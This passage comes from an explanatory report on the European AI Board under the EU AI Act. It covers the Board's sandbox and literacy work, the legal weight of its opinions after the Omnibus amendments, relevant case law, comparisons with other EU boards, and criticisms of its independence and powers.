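The Board has mainly exchanged experience on sandboxes. In March 2025 it admitted the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators, a network of financial supervisors, as an observer to its sandbox sub-group. Some of these supervisors ran sandboxes for financial technology before the AI Act existed. A year later, members reviewed the progress of national AI sandboxes and compared good practice. Several states presented their sandbox work again in November 2026, according to the European Commission. At that meeting the Commission also reported on national frameworks for testing autonomous vehicles in real-world conditions.

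These exchanges can help authorities avoid one another's mistakes, but companies cannot see the results. A start-up that wants to compare the conditions for entering a sandbox in Estonia and Belgium will not find them in the Board's endorsed documents. Some delay is understandable, since states have until August 2027 to get their sandboxes running and there are still few completed projects to learn from.

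Austria and Norway presented their work on AI literacy to the Board in December 2024, more than a year and a half before Article 4(3) required the Board to adopt recommendations on it. In September 2026 the Commission updated the Board on the development of those recommendations, and in November member states presented their own literacy initiatives.

The Board had not published any recommendations under Article 4(3) by 4 December 2026. The duty has no deadline and had existed for only four months. The Board could still adopt the text in writing before its next meeting. The Watcher Post's account suggests that the Commission is doing much of the preparation, even though the Act assigns the recommendations to the Board.

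### Coordination among authorities

Early meetings dealt largely with how each state planned to organise its supervision. Malta, Finland and Slovenia described their approaches in December 2024, and a roundtable in March 2025 drew on a survey of the states' plans. Members said they lacked resources, found it hard to recruit technical experts, and wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties.

By autumn 2026 the Board's discussions had moved closer to enforcement. In September it considered a programme under which market surveillance authorities would temporarily send staff to the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for most AI systems that EU institutions use, so inspectors could gain practical experience there and bring it back to their own authorities. This would help build expertise under Article 66(j), but the Board has not announced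 a decision. In November states exchanged experience of dealing with prohibited AI practices.

The Board has not published a common inspection method or the results of a joint investigation. Its standing sub-group for market surveillance may be doing some of this work on its own. Inspectors also have reasons to keep the details of open cases confidential, so a lack of publications is weaker evidence of inactivity on this task than on written opinions.

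### Tasks with little or no public output

The Board may give opinions on its own initiative, but none of the six documents is presented as an own-initiative opinion. The law required the two adequacy assessments, and the medical devices document answers practical questions. The survey report on standards comes closest, since it covers needs that the Commission had not yet turned into a request.

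The Omnibus was an obvious subject for an opinion because it changed the Act's deadlines, its prohibited practices and some of the Board's own tasks. The Commission told members about its preparations in October 2025, and Cyprus reported on the negotiations in March 2026, but the Board has published no position on the amendments. A likely reason is that the member states were negotiating the text in the Council, where they could change it rather than just comment on it. An opinion might also have exposed disagreements among governments while they were trying to keep a common position.

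The Board has not published an opinion on a qualified alert either, possibly because no alert has been issued. The scientific panel's members took office only in June 2026, and the European Commission's account of their meeting on 23 November mentions an update on the AI Office's first enforcement actions but no alert. The Board did discuss recent AI incidents in September and November 2026.

The Board has discussed Europe's competitiveness far more than it has published on it. In October 2025 it discussed the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan to get more industries to use AI, along with updates on large computing centres. In November 2026 the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented his work on getting different industries to adopt AI. Article 66(e)(v) allows the Board to issue a written opinion on such topics, but it has not published one.

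In December 2024, Board members heard about cooperation with Singapore, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The overview of international standards is the only document the Board has endorsed on international cooperation. The Board has published nothing specifically on codes of conduct, accountability in AI value chains or changes to the list of high-risk uses.

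## Must the Commission and member states follow the Board's advice, and do they?

Neither the Commission nor any member state has to follow the Board's advice. In three cases, however, the Commission must now take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, which means giving it the greatest weight while remaining free to decide differently. The Board has not yet published an opinion that contradicts the Commission's position, so we don't know how the Commission would handle a serious disagreement.

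### Three levels of legal weight

The weight of the Board's advice depends on which article applies. From weakest to strongest, the levels are:

1. Free advice. Under Article 66, the Board can send the Commission an opinion on digital skills, for example, and the Commission need not reply.
2. Compulsory consultation. The Commission must ask for the Board's view before it issues guidelines on which systems are high-risk, for example, but it only has to consider the answer.
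3. Utmost account. The Commission must give the Board's opinion the greatest weight when it assesses codes of practice under Articles 50(7) and 56(6), and when it writes guidance on post-market monitoring under Article 72(3).

Member states have fewer duties. Under Article 70(8), national authorities that advise companies on the Act take the Board's guidance into account "as appropriate". The provision does not cover their decisions in individual cases. If the Board recommended a common method for testing recruitment software, the Greek authority could mention it in its advice to companies and still use another in its inspections.

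### What could happen in court

No EU court appears to have ruled on these duties under the AI Act, so the best guide is case law from other fields.

The Court of Justice can annul an EU measure if the institution that adopted it broke an essential procedural requirement. In *Germany v Commission* (1998), it annulled a Commission decision on construction products because Germany had not received the draft in German in time for a committee vote. A member state could make a similar argument if the Commission failed to consult the Board when required to, although the Court might consider advice less essential than a vote.

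A bigger obstacle is that much of what the Commission consults the Board about is not binding. In *Fédération bancaire française* (2021), a case about European Banking Authority guidelines, the Court held that non-binding guidelines cannot be challenged in an annulment action, but that national courts can ask it to rule on their validity. A member state therefore probably could not challenge the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems directly, though a company in a dispute with its national authority might still persuade a national court to refer the question to the Court.

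It is less clear whether a member state could bring an annulment action against the Commission's adequacy assessment of a code. According to recital 41 of the Omnibus, the codes have "limited legal effect". But providers of general-purpose models may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, and a state could argue that this is enough of a legal effect for an annulment action.

The Commission might also consult the Board properly and then reject its opinion without explanation. The closest precedent is from telecoms, where national regulators had to take utmost account of a Commission recommendation on call charges and give reasons for departing from it. In *Koninklijke KPN* (2016), the Court held that a national court could depart from the recommended method only for reasons related to the facts of the case, such as features of the national market. If the same reasoning applied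 to the Board's opinions, the Commission would need a specific reason to reject one, and a general preference for its own text would not be enough.

But the telecoms rules expressly required reasons, and Articles 50(7), 56(6) and 72(3) of the AI Act do not. The Omnibus does require them elsewhere, in the new Article 75(2a), which lets a national market surveillance authority ask the AI Office to investigate a system that the AI Office supervises. The AI Office must take utmost account of the request and, within four months, either announce that it will act or explain why it won't. A single national authority therefore has a clearer right to an explanation than the Board, which represents all 27 states. The EU treaties' general duty to give reasons for legal acts may fill the gap, but only if an adequacy assessment counts as a legal act.

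### What the Omnibus changed

| Article | Before 27 July 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| 56(6), codes for general-purpose models | The AI Office and the Board both assessed a code. The Commission could also approve it by implementing act, which made it generally valid in the EU. | The Commission assesses a code, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion. It can no longer approve one by implementing act. |
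| 50(7), codes on AI-generated content | The Commission could approve a code by implementing act. | The Commission assesses a code, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion. |
| 72(3), post-market monitoring plans | The Commission had to adopt a binding template by implementing act. | The Commission must issue guidance with a voluntary template, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion. |

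Under the new Article 56(6), the Board advises on the assessment of codes of practice instead of assessing them itself. The article also names the Commission in place of the AI Office, but Article 3(47) already equated the two, as the marked-up text by Osborne Clarke shows, so only the Board's position changed. Under the old rule, a negative finding by the Board would have left companies with two conflicting assessments of the same code, whereas now only the Commission's finding counts.

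A draft from February 2026 would have kept a larger role for the Board by letting both it and the Commission assess codes on AI-generated content, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects remarks from 21 member states. Estonia objected to naming the Board separately because it considered the Board "part of the Commission structure". This view is surprising because Estonia has a seat on the Board, and the Board's own rules call it an "independent advisory group".

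Member states also lost the right to a vote, because implementing acts of this kind go to a committee of their representatives. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) treats the Board as that committee, but Article 98 provides for a separate one. The committee can endorse a draft only by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population. If 14 states oppose the draft, the Commission has to amend it or take it to an appeal committee. In the Board, the same 14 states can adopt a negative opinion, but the Commission could still publish a positive assessment of the code the next day.

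France expressed a "strong reservation" about this change and asked for the old approval procedure to be restored. It argued that only implementing acts guarantee member states' "effective control" over codes with such far-reaching consequences, and that the Board offers less legal certainty and oversight. None of the other 20 states raised the same objection in their comments on the two paragraphs. The European Union justified the change in recital 41 by saying that voluntary codes with limited legal effect do not strictly need an implementing act.

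France was right that a vote gives states more control than an opinion, but the old procedure was weaker than France implied. The Commission did not have to approve a code, so it could avoid the committee by relying on the adequacy assessments. States still vote if the Commission finds a code inadequate and proposes binding common rules instead. But the Commission decides whether a code is inadequate, and if it accepts one against the Board's advice, the committee does not vote.

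### An example: post-market monitoring

The Commission must issue its guidance on post-market monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. These plans describe how the provider of a high-risk system will collect and analyse information on the system's performance once customers are using it.

Suppose the Commission's draft template lets a maker of recruitment software report one overall error rate. In June 2027, 16 states vote for a Board opinion asking for separate rates for women and men. The Commission could change the template, or keep it and explain why separate rates would be too burdensome for small companies. It could also keep the template without explanation, which would be hardest to reconcile with "utmost account". The Board could not delay publication in any of these cases.

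The disagreement could continue after publication because the template is voluntary, so a national authority could follow the Board's opinion and advise companies to add the separate rates. A company selling the same software in two countries might then receive different advice in each. Neither the Commission's guidance nor the Board's opinion would bind a court deciding what Article 72 requires. Companies would have little time to resolve any conflicting advice, because most of the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, three months after the deadline for the guidance.

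Under the original Article 72(3), the 16 states could have blocked the template in committee, at least temporarily. They have lost that power, but the document also matters less now because it is not binding, as the original template would have been. Recital 41 presents the change as a benefit for providers, who can adapt their monitoring to their own systems.

It is less clear what would happen if the Board gave no opinion, because Article 72(3) sets no deadline for the Board and does not cover this case. The Commission could reduce this risk by requesting the opinion early, or by proposing a written procedure, in which silence counts as agreement.

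### How other EU boards compare

Three other EU boards also bring national authorities together, and each has a stronger hold on them than the AI Board does.

| Board | Members | Effect on national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | They take its advice into account "as appropriate" when they give guidance |
| European Data Protection Board (EDPB) | Heads of data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) | It can settle certain disputes between them with binding decisions |
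| BEREC, the body of telecoms regulators | Heads or senior representatives of national regulators | They must take utmost account of its guidelines and opinions |
| European Board for Digital Services | National coordinators for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | They must give reasons if they do not follow opinions addressed to them |

In 2023 a binding decision by the EDPB led the Irish data protection authority to fine Meta €1.2 billion for transferring personal data to the United States, although the Irish draft decision had not included a fine. The EDPB needs the power to issue binding decisions partly because one national authority often leads a case for the whole EU. Under the AI Act, by contrast, market surveillance authorities mostly act on their own territory.

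In telecoms, national regulators and the Commission must take "utmost account" of BEREC's guidelines, opinions and recommendations in general. The AI Act requires this for the Board's opinions in only three provisions, all addressed to the Commission.

The European Board for Digital Services is closer to the AI Board, since its opinions are not binding. It is formally less independent because the Commission chairs it, but a national authority that ignores its advice has to justify doing so. The board also plans its work publicly. In November 2026 it adopted a work plan for 2027 with six priorities, according to the European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2026). Outsiders can use the plan to check a year later what the board has achieved.

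### What happened to the members' requests

The minutes of the Board's meeting on 24 March 2025, published by the European Commission, contain several requests that can be compared with later events. They list participants from every member state except Romania.

Several members asked for guidance on the rules for notifying authorities and notified bodies, and the AI Office promised to work on it. Part of the answer came in the Omnibus, which introduced a single application for organisations that want to examine products under both the AI Act and other EU product law, and a list of codes that specify which types of AI system each body may examine. These changes address practical problems the authorities faced, but the Omnibus does not attribute them to the Board.

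Members also wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties, and the AI Office promised guidance on this too. A letter to member states from Roberto Viola of the Commission includes practical guidance on Article 99(2), which requires states to notify the Commission of their penalty rules. It is unclear whether the letter was a response to the Board's request. Helping states notify their rules also does not by itself align the fines. Two countries could both notify their rules correctly even if one typically fined a company €50,000 for missing documentation and the other €5 million.

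The clearest change is in how the Commission consults member states. Several members had asked it to consult states more and give them more time. In late 2024 they discussed the guidelines on prohibited practices about two months before publication. For the transparency guidelines, the AI Office (2025) asked states to nominate experts by 15 October 2025 for a first sub-group meeting on 23 October, and the final guidelines came out almost nine months later. The longer lead time fits the members' request, although the Commission may also have wanted early help with a difficult subject. The Omnibus then added the duty to involve the Board in guidelines under Article 96(1).

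These examples suggest that the Board has influenced when and how the Commission consults states, but they provide little evidence about its influence on the content of the Commission's texts. That influence is hard to judge from the minutes because they name a member's position only at that member's request. "Several" members could mean four states or fifteen, and nobody outside the meeting can check whether the Commission responds more readily to large countries.

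The secretariats of the European Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties also asked for observer status, and the Board left their request open in March 2025. The European Commission's current page about the Board does not list them as observers, but it also leaves out Ukraine and Moldova, so the omission does not prove that the request failed.

### Criticisms and replies

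One criticism is that the Board depends on the institution it advises. The AI Office prepares the Board's meetings, chairs its sub-groups and drafts its minutes. It can also limit national delegations to two people at physical meetings. The Board's rules of procedure provide some safeguards. A simple majority of members can require the AI Office to convene a meeting, members can object to the draft minutes, and the AI Office has no vote. These rules allow a majority to have a subject discussed, but they do not give it staff to write an alternative to the Commission's draft, whereas BEREC has its own office.

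Novelli and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that too many bodies have related tasks. They reject merging the Board with the AI Office, because the Board represents governments while the AI Office helps carry out the Commission's decisions. They propose merging the advisory forum and the scientific panel, or at least having them publish a joint annual report. The Board would then receive technical and social advice together. They also suggest a coordination hub for all the EU bodies that deal with AI.

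The case for merging the forum and the panel looks weaker now that both exist. The panel has begun contributing to the AI Office's questions to individual companies, and its members must be independent of AI providers. The forum includes industry representatives, so a merged body would need strict internal barriers. A joint report would avoid this problem and could still show the Board where the two groups disagree.

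Novelli and colleagues' most serious criticism is that the Board cannot overturn national decisions or settle disputes between authorities. They fear that some states will interpret the Act in their own way, and they are particularly concerned about facial recognition and similar surveillance in countries where democracy is in decline. A government there might use such systems against legitimate protests while the national authority did nothing.

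The Board's members represent the states that enforce the Act, so they can put common advice into practice at home without an EU order. This works well when a state lacks expertise, but not when its government opposes the advice. Article 81 also lets the Commission decide whether a national measure against an AI system is justified if another state's authority objects. This procedure is of little use when an authority does nothing, because there is no measure to object to. The Commission would then have to take the state to court for breaching EU law, which can take years.

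Thirdly, the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive power over more AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms. This reduces the risk that one lenient national authority will shield a big technology company, as critics accused the Irish data protection authority of doing. But a police force that buys a facial recognition system from a company remains under national supervision, so the change does not solve the surveillance problem.

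In their joint opinion of January 2026 on the Omnibus, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) criticised the Board's composition and asked for the EDPB to have an advisory role and observer status. The aim was consistency in EU-level sandboxes, according to *Joint Opinion on the European Commission’s Proposal* (2026), a summary by Croatia's data protection authority, AZOP. The EDPS already attends as an observer, but it supervises the EU's own institutions. The EDPB would add the national authorities that supervise companies' use of personal data.

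The legislators did not give the EDPB a seat on the European AI Board. The joint opinion also asked for data protection authorities to be directly involved in supervising how sandboxes process personal data. The original Act already required national authorities to involve them. The Omnibus added, in Article 58(1)(d), that the Commission's implementing acts on sandboxes must cover the role of data protection authorities where relevant. The AI Board could still admit the EDPB as an observer without a change in the law. Its 2024 rules allow the AI Office to grant an organisation observer status, for a single meeting or longer, if the AI Board and the Commission agree.
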